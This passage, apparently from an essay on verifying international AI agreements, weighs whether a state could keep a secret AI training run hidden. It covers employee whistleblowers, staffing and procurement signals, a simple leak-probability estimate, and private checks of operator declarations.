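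Spending and staffing can also reveal secret AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for purchases of chips and data-centre components and keeping track of the few hundred to few thousand people with the skills to build advanced AI or the chips for it. This would help more against a new secret project than against a state laboratory that already has the machine and the staff.

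### Could a closed site keep it secret?

One objection to relying on employees is that states already know how to keep this kind of secret. A weapons institute vets its staff, watches them and tells each of them only what the job requires. The administrator who assigns 500 nodes to an unnamed project may believe it is a classified simulation, and asking would be an offence. The mining cases do little to answer this objection, because they became public only after operators, police or courts chose to talk about them. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might have enough loyal employees, and keep them separate enough, for everyone involved to lie successfully.

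A large AI project involves many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google more than 1,250 for Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues count the cluster's managers, the researchers and the officials who gave the order as potential witnesses to a secret run on a known machine. A secret data centre would add builders, electricians, suppliers and accountants. Precautions against discovery can add more. Satellites could not see an underwater data centre, for example, but few companies know how to build one, and the staff of the company that built it would know about it.

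A hidden project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows enough to expose it has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With 300 such people, the chance that somebody talks within three years is 1 − 0.999^900, or 59 per cent. With 30 it is 9 per cent. The real chances are not independent, since one security service vets and frightens everybody. But the calculation shows why a state would try to keep the group small, and why an agreement would try to raise each person's chance of speaking, for instance with rewards or asylum. The US programme that pays people for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher.

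Keeping a project secret from employees also protects it less well when inspectors can compare employees' answers with the operator's declarations. If the operator declares that half of the machine was down for repairs in August, a technician who has never heard of the secret project may remember that every rack ran hot all month. Baker and colleagues propose that employees privately check the declarations about their own work, at a computer whose screen neither their employer nor the inspector can see. All the relevant staff would visit the inspectors regularly and for the same length of time, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informer.

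The US National Academies consider human sources the surest way to find a secret store of warheads, partly because a store needs few people and produces few signals. An AI supercomputer is easier to find, since it uses megawatts of power and needs constant maintenance. But a training run ends after a few weeks and the finished model fits on a single disk, so an inspector who arrives a year later would depend on stored records and people's memories.

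The reply is therefore convincing for a project the size of the leading companies', but much less so for one run of 10^25 FLOP at a closed laboratory that already owns the machine. Such a run might need only a few dozen informed people for two months, all of them used to secrecy. Hiding it could become even easier if AI systems take over more of the engineering. Scher expects that once they can do most AI research, a secret project will need computing power but hardly any human experts. Some people would still have to run the building and give the orders, but inspectors would have fewer people to interview and would depend more on records from the chips.
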